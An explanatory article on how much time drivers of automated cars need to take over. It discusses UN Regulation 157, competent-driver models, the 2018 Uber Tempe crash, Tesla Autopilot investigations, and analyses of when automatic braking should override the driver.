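A car could predict how long the driver will need to take over by using cameras that follow the driver's eyes, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and information about the traffic. Liang and colleagues consider hand and foot position a well-tested predictor, while eye tracking and heart-rate monitoring still need more work. Liang, Calvert and van Lint's 2025 preprint of the review describes neural networks that predict takeover time from such data. It also describes a simpler model based on how distracted the driver is and how often they have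 taken over before. The model's developers later extended it to include fatigue and traffic.

The prediction has a circular element, because takeover time depends on the budget that the car is trying to choose. Suppose a driver takes 1.15 seconds plus 0.27 for every second of budget, which gives 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget. A car that predicts 3.04 and adds a 6-second buffer will offer 9.04 seconds. The driver then takes 3.6 and has 5.4 left instead of 6. To leave the full 6 seconds, the car must offer

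(1.15 + 6) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 9.8 seconds

The correction is less than a second, so this problem is fairly easy to solve.

Variation in a driver's takeover time from one occasion to the next is harder to deal with. Zhang and colleagues found that when average takeover times are longer, they also vary more. Suppose the standard deviation of log takeover time is 0.48 for everyone, and each driver gets a 6-second buffer on top of their predicted median. A driver with a predicted median of 2 seconds then has about a 0.2% chance of not taking over in time, compared with about 5% for a driver with a predicted median of 5 seconds. The buffer should therefore grow with the predicted time. A good prediction would remove some of the variation, but nobody can predict whether a driver will drop the phone or miss the button.

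A fixed budget also avoids the consequences of wrong predictions. If the car mistakes a drowsy driver for an alert one, it will shorten the budget for someone who needs more time. Liang and colleagues point out that after a crash, it could be hard to decide whether the driver was too slow or the car had offered too little time. They want cars to present the budget as an uncertain estimate and to make their own limitations clear.

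The most basic limit is how far ahead the car can detect a problem. To give the driver 10 seconds at 130 km/h, the car must detect the need for a takeover 361 metres in advance. That is easy for a motorway exit on the car's map, but much harder when there is debris in the lane or a sensor fails. An adaptive system can choose when to issue a request only if it detects the problem early enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, which would give every driver more time.

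Designers can also shorten the time drivers need. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever an urgent request is possible, and suggest that drivers use a mounted screen instead. In their model, free hands save about half a second in an urgent takeover. This approach also doesn't require the car to predict anything.

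## The ten-second takeover request in car regulation

International law sets the same minimum response time for every driver, although a car could in principle adjust the time to the driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must stop by itself, but normally it may not begin to do so until ten seconds after the request.

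The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, a speed suited to traffic jams. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

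### When the car must ask, and when it must not wait

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway stretch, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue the request immediately if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

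The request consists of a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car switches off any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, the warnings must become stronger and include something the driver can feel. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Drivers can take over by holding the wheel if the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

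If nobody takes over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. The driver gets at least ten seconds after the request before the car may begin the manoeuvre, and the regulation sets no general latest time for beginning it. But after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a brake fault, the car may begin it immediately.

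The car must make an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision. It brakes as hard as necessary and may also swerve. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

### Two requests, second by second

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, towards the end of the stretch where its system can operate. It must leave room for ten seconds of driving and for a stop at 4 m/s²:

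distance = 10*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

The table compares this with an unplanned event, in which the car detects a load in the lane 250 metres ahead. The driver does nothing in either case.

| Seconds after request | End of the stretch, 524 metres ahead | Load in the lane, 250 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Request begins; car stays at 130 km/h | Request begins; car brakes at 2.6 m/s² |
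| 4 | Warnings escalate; 380 metres left | Warnings escalate; 126 metres left, 92 km/h |
| 10 | Automatic stop begins; 163 metres left | 19 metres left, 36 km/h |
| 14 | Still braking | Car has stopped |
| 19 | Car has stopped | – |

A driver who takes over ten seconds after the request for a planned event has only 4.5 seconds at full speed before reaching the event, so a sensible manufacturer would issue the request much earlier than the regulation requires.

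The car cannot hold its speed for ten seconds, because it would reach the load in the lane after seven. The regulation lets it stop during the request when something is blocking the way. If the car had detected the load only 120 metres ahead, it would have needed to brake at 5.4 m/s². Braking that hard is an emergency manoeuvre and would have stopped the car in under seven seconds.

Avoiding the load does not depend on the driver in either version. The ten seconds matter most when the car can keep driving for a limited time, for example when the lane markings disappear or heavy rain sets in.

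### Why ten seconds

The regulation does not explain the ten-second figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an index of the drafting papers, shows that Germany submitted a consolidated draft in January 2019 and that the associations of car manufacturers and parts suppliers added their own text to it. The papers' titles do not identify a source for the figure. Other provisions are easier to trace. For example, the index lists a paper that Germany submitted in February 2020 on the reasons for the rules about cars that cut in.

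The research available when countries adopted the regulation in June 2020 supports a figure of roughly ten seconds, but not exactly ten. The figure is probably a rounded judgement, like the thirty minutes allowed to reactor operators.

Ten seconds is a reasonably generous minimum for drivers who are awake, judging by the takeover experiments. Given the spread of takeover times estimated earlier, about 1.6 drivers in 1,000 would take longer than that. About 3 in 100 would take longer than six seconds, which would leave them less than the four seconds that drivers in one experiment needed to handle the situation after taking over.

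A driver holding a phone is more likely to need over ten seconds, and the car does not switch off the phone when it switches off its own screens. The model described earlier suggests a median takeover time of 5.2 seconds for a driver with a phone in traffic and no urgency. At that median, about 9% of drivers would take longer than ten seconds, though some of them would probably respond faster once the warnings escalated.

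Ten seconds is of little use to a driver who is asleep, so the regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. If a driver fell asleep just after passing the check, the car could take 30 seconds to detect it, 15 to warn the driver, 10 to wait for a response to the takeover request and 9 to stop. Starting at 130 km/h, it would cover about 2.1 kilometres in those 64 seconds, which is tolerable only because the car is still driving itself.

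### Does a car that can stop itself need a prompt driver?

If a car can always bring itself to a safe stop, a driver who responds late, or never, causes a delay instead of a crash. Designers would then not need to debate whether ten seconds is enough. They could let the driver sleep, as Level 4 automation allows in principle.

The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder but can also be its own lane. If it stops in its lane, the drivers behind have limited time to react. At 130 km/h, a surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs about 147 metres to stop behind a stationary car. At 60 km/h, the same driver needs about 45 metres. Stopping in the lane is therefore easier to defend in a traffic jam, for which the original regulation was written, than on a fast motorway.

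Countries and manufacturers knew about the problem. The manufacturers' association submitted an analysis of lane changes during automatic stops in February 2020, and Britain was drafting rules for such lane changes, according to a later session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The current text permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during an automatic stop. Even so, there may not be a hard shoulder, or a gap in the traffic to reach it.

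The rules for changing lanes also depend on other drivers' response times. The car must aim not to make a driver approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s². For this calculation, the driver behind starts braking 1.4 seconds after the car begins to cross the line. This delay falls to 0.4 seconds if the car has already been moving sideways for a second, and to zero if its indicator has also been on for three seconds.

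Automatic stops could be fairly common. If 100,000 cars each issued one takeover request a day, and 3.6 drivers in 1,000 failed to respond within ten seconds, there would be 360 automatic stops a day. The failure rate is the earlier estimate that includes a few drivers who are asleep. Waiting 15 seconds would reduce the number of stops to about 210, but an impaired car would have to keep driving longer.

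A driver's quick response matters most when the car itself has failed. Under the regulation, a system that can no longer meet its requirements after a severe failure should still aim to return control safely to the driver. A car that has lost some of its sensors or braking may be unable to stop safely in a good place. The car's ability to stop itself therefore makes a slow driver much less dangerous in ordinary conditions, but it is a weaker substitute for the driver after a severe failure.

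### The competent and careful driver

A takeover request would be useless when another car suddenly cuts in. In such cases, the regulation uses human response time to decide which crashes the automated car must avoid. Where the regulation has no more specific rule, the car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An annex offers two computer models of such a driver as guidance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission research publication, explains that these models separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones. If the model driver avoids the crash in a simulation, the automated car must avoid it too.

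In the first model, the driver starts to perceive a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Perception takes 0.4 seconds, and another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The model driver brakes only if the time-to-collision is below two seconds.

Suppose the automated car is travelling 36 km/h faster than the car cutting in, so the gap closes by 10 metres every second. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts braking, and by another 9.5 metres while the driver slows to the other car's speed. A crash is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car began to stray.

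The model driver's 1.15 seconds before braking is close to the 1.25 seconds measured for drivers facing an unexpected but common event. If the model driver took 1.5 seconds, as a truly surprised driver does, it would need a gap of 24.5 metres to avoid a crash, and the machine would be excused for crashes that began with gaps between 21 and 24.5 metres. Assuming a fast driver therefore makes the machine's test harder, whereas assuming fast pilots made the 737 MAX easier to approve.

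The regulation also has a separate, binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car if, when that car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

time-to-collision > *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) interprets this as a reaction time of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². That looks far faster than any human, but the rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Counted from then, the machine has 1.07 seconds, nearly as long as the model driver. In the same example, the rule covers gaps of more than 11.8 metres at the lane marking, or 19 metres when the movement became visible. The starting points are not identical, so the difference between 19 and 21 metres means little.

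The second model represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it, gently at first. Its reaction time is also 0.75 seconds. Researchers still test automated cars against this model, as in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested whether the two models behave like good drivers. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded volunteers driving on American roads. In each, another car cut in and an undistracted driver avoided it by braking. They then replaced the driver with each model in turn.

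| Result compared with the real driver | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

Olleja and colleagues concluded that the first model is less competent than the driver it is meant to represent and that the second may be too careful. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because every real driver in the sample avoided a crash and a model could at best match that record. But only three of the 685 events from which the researchers selected the near-crashes were crashes, so leaving them out probably made little difference.

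The three crashes matter for approval because a manufacturer that relied on the first model could classify a cut-in as unpreventable even though an attentive driver had avoided it on a real road. The second model would set a stricter standard, but the regulation allows guidance from either. The regulation also states that automated cars may be able to avoid some crashes that the models classify as unpreventable.

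### Rules and cars in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted a broader set of rules that covers automated driving beyond motorways and is due to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two versions. One is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. The other, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July. Until then, Regulation 157 remains the main international rule for cars that let the driver look away.

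The new rules distinguish features that need a person to take over on request from those that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, says both types must aim to stop in a safe location. A working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs recommended deleting an explanation of how the two types should differ in stopping because the drafting group had not fully explored the differences.

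The new rules keep the standard of a competent and careful human driver. But they rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe, and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. That could allow time budgets better suited to each car, but regulators would have to judge the evidence for them. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that test users should represent the system's expected users, not just engineers. It also proposed removing references to user numbers and sample-size statistics from the guidance on testing how cars fall back to a safe state, although small trials would reveal little about the slowest drivers.

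China is preparing mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that set more detailed technical requirements than the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that by June the drafting was complete and the approval process had begun.

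In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard sets a minimum time for a takeover request. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the draft global rules in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Countries that have signed the relevant agreement are expected to begin the process of adopting the rules, but they can decline if they explain why.

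Few cars have let their drivers look away from the road. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. It also offered the system in California and Nevada. BMW followed in 2024. China approved its first two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, in December 2025, for limited stretches of road. Mercedes-Benz launched a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot in early 2026.

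Level 2 systems come under a separate rule, UN Regulation 171. A driver who reads a message in a Level 2 car has no guarantee of ten seconds' warning, or of any warning.

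## The 2018 Tempe crash: a test car that left emergency braking to its driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to brake in an emergency, but the car sounded its first alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

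### The last six seconds

The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports what the system recorded. In the table, the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Feet from impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
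|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 350 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 325 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 265 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 243 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 235 to 170 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 160 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
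| 2.5 | 155 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 92 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 73 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 12 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0 | 0 | – | Impact at 39 mph |

The 1.2 seconds replaced an earlier figure of 1.3 from the NTSB's preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) covered.

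The system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not calculate how she was moving. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

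Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The sensors had therefore provided enough information in time to prevent the crash, but the old software did not use it.

### What the operator was doing

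The operator's phone was streaming a television show. About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, and looked up again about one second before impact. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The operator took about a second to start steering after looking up, which is quick for a surprised driver, so nearly all the lost time was spent looking away.

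The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had also cut each car's crew from two people to one.

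### One second without braking

The software recognised an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that time, but the software did not alert the operator that the second had begun.

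If the hazard remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the delay to Uber's worry that the system would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres in response. A needless hard stop can cause a rear-end crash, and other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking played a part in any of those crashes.

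Cars sold to the public also brake when nothing is in the way. NHTSA investigated complaints that Tesla cars slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead. The agency closed the investigation, which covered 695,000 cars, because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This does not show that unnecessary full emergency stops would be equally harmless.

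The NTSB gives no separate reason for Uber's decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Uber was probably worried about false alarms and expected the operator to handle real emergencies. But braking can make a collision less severe even when it can't prevent one. A car traveling at 30 mph has about 40% less kinetic energy than it has at 39 mph.

The rule also left the operator very little time. At 44 mph, the car needs about 134 feet to stop within the software's limits, and it covers that distance in 2.1 seconds at that speed, so a stationary obstacle in the road became an emergency only when it was less than 2.1 seconds away. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so an operator braking fully could stop it in about 70 feet, which it covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. Even an operator who noticed the emergency as soon as the software did would have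 had only about one second to start braking, while a surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds.

The delay also made the software unlikely to brake hard afterwards. If the car could not avoid an obstacle within the software's limits at the start of the second, it could not do so at the end, when it was some 60 feet closer. Hard braking could follow only if the object had moved or the software's assessment of the danger had been wrong.

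After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the system brake hard to make a collision less severe, and let braking build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car needs only about a third as much distance to stop from 25 mph as from 43 mph, so the software can wait until an object is much closer before it brakes. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay at 45 mph without more false alarms.

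### What earlier braking or an alert could have achieved

Suppose the car had followed its recorded speeds until the brakes came on and then slowed at a steady 0.92 g. If it had braked fully as soon as the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in about 68 feet, just short of Herzberg. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit her at about 13 mph. Full braking after the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to 36 mph.

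Removing the delay without changing the braking limits would have helped much less. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn. If the software had increased the braking from there as fast as its limits allowed, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph. With the later limit of 20 m/s³ and the same maximum deceleration of 0.71 g, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

An alert would have helped only if it had come much earlier. The next table shows the estimated impact speed for two response times: 1.5 seconds, typical of a surprised driver, and three seconds, which this operator took to respond to a different alert about 19 minutes before the crash.

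| Alert, seconds before impact | Operator brakes after 1.5 seconds | Operator brakes after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Car stops | Car stops |
| 3.9 | Car stops | 17 mph |
| 2.5 | 13 mph | 39 mph |
| 1.2 | 39 mph | 39 mph |

According to Volvo's simulation, the car's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic braking would have followed at 1.4 seconds. Without any response from the driver, the braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In many cases the car did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

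Uber's self-driving system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems after the crash.

An operator watching the road would not have needed an alert. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg, and investigators found the street lighting sufficient to see her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped the car by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve 243 feet away.

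Those figures are probably too low. They appear to come from subtracting the full 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, but a car that brakes steadily travels only half as far in that time as it would at its initial speed. The time-to-brake formula for a driver approaching a pedestrian gives 4.3 seconds from the first detection and 2.6 seconds from the end of the curve. Either would have been enough time for a surprised driver who was watching the road.

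The time the operator had to respond therefore depended on what was supposed to prompt the response. An operator relying on their own eyes had at least 2.6 seconds, but one who learned of the danger when the software recognised it would have had less than a tenth of a second to start braking. The alert sounded about a second after it had become too late to stop. Uber's design could work only if the operator watched constantly, which people do poorly when a system rarely fails.

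### Tesla's Autopilot: visible hazards and late responses

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. NHTSA first investigated crashes into emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that in the cases with video, drivers should have been able to see those vehicles for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash.

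NHTSA then widened the investigation and reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies 467 that fit one of three patterns. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. In 111, the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 the car left a slippery road. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

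For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or 54%. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 65 mph and can brake at 0.7 g, the driver must start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Five seconds of visibility leaves 2.9 seconds to respond. That is ample time for someone watching the road, but the average driver takes almost that long to resume control after a takeover request, and these drivers were not guaranteed a request.

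In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could determine how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Some of these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks were not enough to keep them watching the road.

These figures show that many of the crashes happened even though a driver who was watching would have had time to act. Because the figures leave out every hazard that drivers avoided, they cannot be used to work out how often Autopilot drivers respond too late.

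In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an optional setting that makes it clearer when automatic steering has switched off
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
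- larger, more visible alerts on some models

The update is mainly meant to keep drivers watching, so that they can use the time they already have. None of its five parts makes the car detect obstacles earlier.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to check whether the update worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already found 20 crashes involving updated cars, nine of them frontal. It could not tell whether the crash rate had fallen without those cars' mileage, so it asked Tesla for it. When testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the recall had done little to solve the problem.

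By January 2026, Tesla had dealt with 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is unclear whether NHTSA has decided if the update is adequate. In March 2026 the agency moved a separate investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system to a stage that often precedes a recall. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

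## When the machine can also be wrong: calculations for braking and for rejected take-offs

Uber held back its test car's emergency braking because the software might react to hazards that did not exist. Any designer who lets a machine act when a human would be too slow takes a similar risk, and a few researchers have tried to calculate when that risk is worth taking. Much of their work challenges the long-standing principle that a person must always have the final say over automation.

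### The principle of human authority

The principle belongs to human-centred automation. Billings (1991) set out guidelines for this approach at NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. The National Academies quote the report's definition: "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives". Charles Billings and David Woods, another automation researcher, reasoned that people must be in command because they are responsible for safety.

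There is also a practical need for people to deal with events the designers did not foresee and to be the last line of defence when automation fails, as O'Hara and Higgins (2020) point out in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the NRC.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, object that a person can understand a situation perfectly and still run out of time. They ask whether a machine that has detected the danger should do nothing because nobody has ordered it to act. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, had already concluded that insisting on human control in every situation was unwise. The engineer William Rouse wrote in 1988 that people most need help when they are too busy to ask for it. Anyone with time to instruct and supervise a machine could probably do the task without it.

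The principle allows automation only up to a certain level on a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, treats level 5 as the highest level that leaves the person in charge.

In practice, the difference between levels 6 and 7 depends on response time. If people take a median of 2.4 seconds to respond, with the spread assumed in the earlier lognormal example, only about 36% could respond in time to use a two-second veto window. For the rest, level 6 would be effectively the same as level 7.

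### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan analyse a car whose driver has not reacted when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The car's computer has to assess whether the situation is dangerous and whether the driver is already braking. If it classifies the situation as dangerous and the driver as not braking, it can sound a warning or apply the brakes.

Let *d* be the chance that the computer detects a real danger, *b* the chance that it correctly sees that the driver is not braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, then

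P(warning prevents the accident) = *d* × *b* × *r*

P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = *d* × *b*

The chance of success with a warning is therefore the chance with automatic braking multiplied by *r*. Since *r* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, provided that the brakes work and the computer applies them early enough.

The warning system and the automatic braking system share the computer's errors. If the computer misses a danger, neither system responds. If it fails to register that the driver is already braking, the system acts unnecessarily, but this should be rare because a car can easily detect whether the brake pedal is pressed. The serious error is detecting danger when there is none. This is equally likely with either system, but a false warning is only annoying, while unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

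Inagaki and Sheridan do not assign a weight to these errors. Their model can therefore show only that automatic braking prevents more accidents, not that it is the better choice overall.

### When automatic braking is worth the false alarms

This illustration adds invented numbers to the model. It covers 10 million encounters with other vehicles in which the driver is not braking. One in 10,000 is dangerous. The computer detects 99% of the dangers and is 99% reliable at checking whether the driver is braking. It also wrongly detects danger in 1 of every 1,000 safe encounters.

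Drivers' response times follow the same lognormal distribution as before, so 7.1% of drivers respond too late when they have 5 seconds and 0.22% when they have 10 seconds. Every driver who responds in time avoids the accident.

| | Warning, 5 seconds available | Warning, 10 seconds available | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accidents because the computer gave no help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
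| Accidents because the driver was late | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| False warnings or false brakings | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

With 5 seconds available, automatic braking prevents 70 more accidents than a warning, but it also replaces 9,900 false warnings with false brakings. It is worthwhile if one accident does more than about 140 times the extra harm of a false braking over a false warning. With 10 seconds available, automatic braking prevents only about two more accidents than a warning, so an accident would have to do about 4,600 times that extra harm.

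In general, if *p* is the chance of danger, *f* the chance of a false detection and *q* the share of drivers who respond too late, the break-even point is

accident cost / extra harm of a false braking = (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *d* × *q*)

or about 10.1/*q* with these figures. The reliability of the check on the driver cancels out, because a computer that wrongly thinks the driver is braking withholds both useful and useless help. Danger that is ten times rarer raises the break-even point tenfold, and a tenfold cut in false detections lowers it by the same factor.

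The formula also gives a response threshold. Suppose that one false braking in 1,000 causes a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, and that false brakings do no other harm. An accident is then 1,000 times as harmful as the average false braking, and automatic braking is worthwhile whenever more than about 1% of drivers would respond too late. With these response times, that happens when drivers have less than about 7.7 seconds. A designer who thought false braking ten times as harmful would set the threshold at about 4.6 seconds for the same drivers.

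Some drivers ignore warnings however much time they have. If 5% do, the break-even points become about 86 with 5 seconds available and 190 with 10 seconds. Extra time then makes much less difference, and automatic braking with 10 seconds available is far easier to justify than if every driver tried to respond.

### Waiting for better evidence

A computer can reduce false detections by collecting more information before it decides. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that this puts warnings at a disadvantage, because waiting leaves the driver less time to respond.

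In the illustration, suppose that waiting until the driver has 5 seconds left instead of 10 cuts false detections from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A warning system then gives 990 false warnings instead of 9,900, but 70 drivers respond too late instead of two. The break-even point for automatic braking falls from 4,600 to about 14, because there are fewer false brakings and more late drivers.

Automatic braking can wait even longer, as Auto GCAS does, because it doesn't need to leave time for a human to respond. A warning has to come early to be useful, but that matters less because a false warning does little harm.

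A car can therefore both warn the driver and brake by itself. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a pre-crash system that first tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, and brakes only if the driver is late. How much the automatic braking helps depends on how many drivers still fail to respond in time after the warning. In the illustration, if everyone tries to respond and has 10 seconds, there are about two accidents left for the brakes to prevent, compared with about 51 if 5% of drivers ignore warnings.

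However, a designer who warns early to give people more time could lose part of that time to false alarms. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka report in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake in driving experiments. If false alarms raised the median response time from 2.4 to 3 seconds, the share of drivers who respond too late with 5 seconds available would rise from 7% to 15%.

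### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

A machine can also take over to prevent an action. In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, a driver is about to move into the next lane while a faster car approaches from behind. The computer must first recognise the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check whether the move is safe.

During a lane change, the computer can give a warning, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Stiffening the wheel is called soft protection, because the driver can override it by pushing harder. Ignoring the steering is hard protection, which the driver cannot override. If the computer correctly identifies the driver's intention and the traffic situation, hard protection always works, while a warning or a stiffer wheel works only if the driver gives up the lane change.

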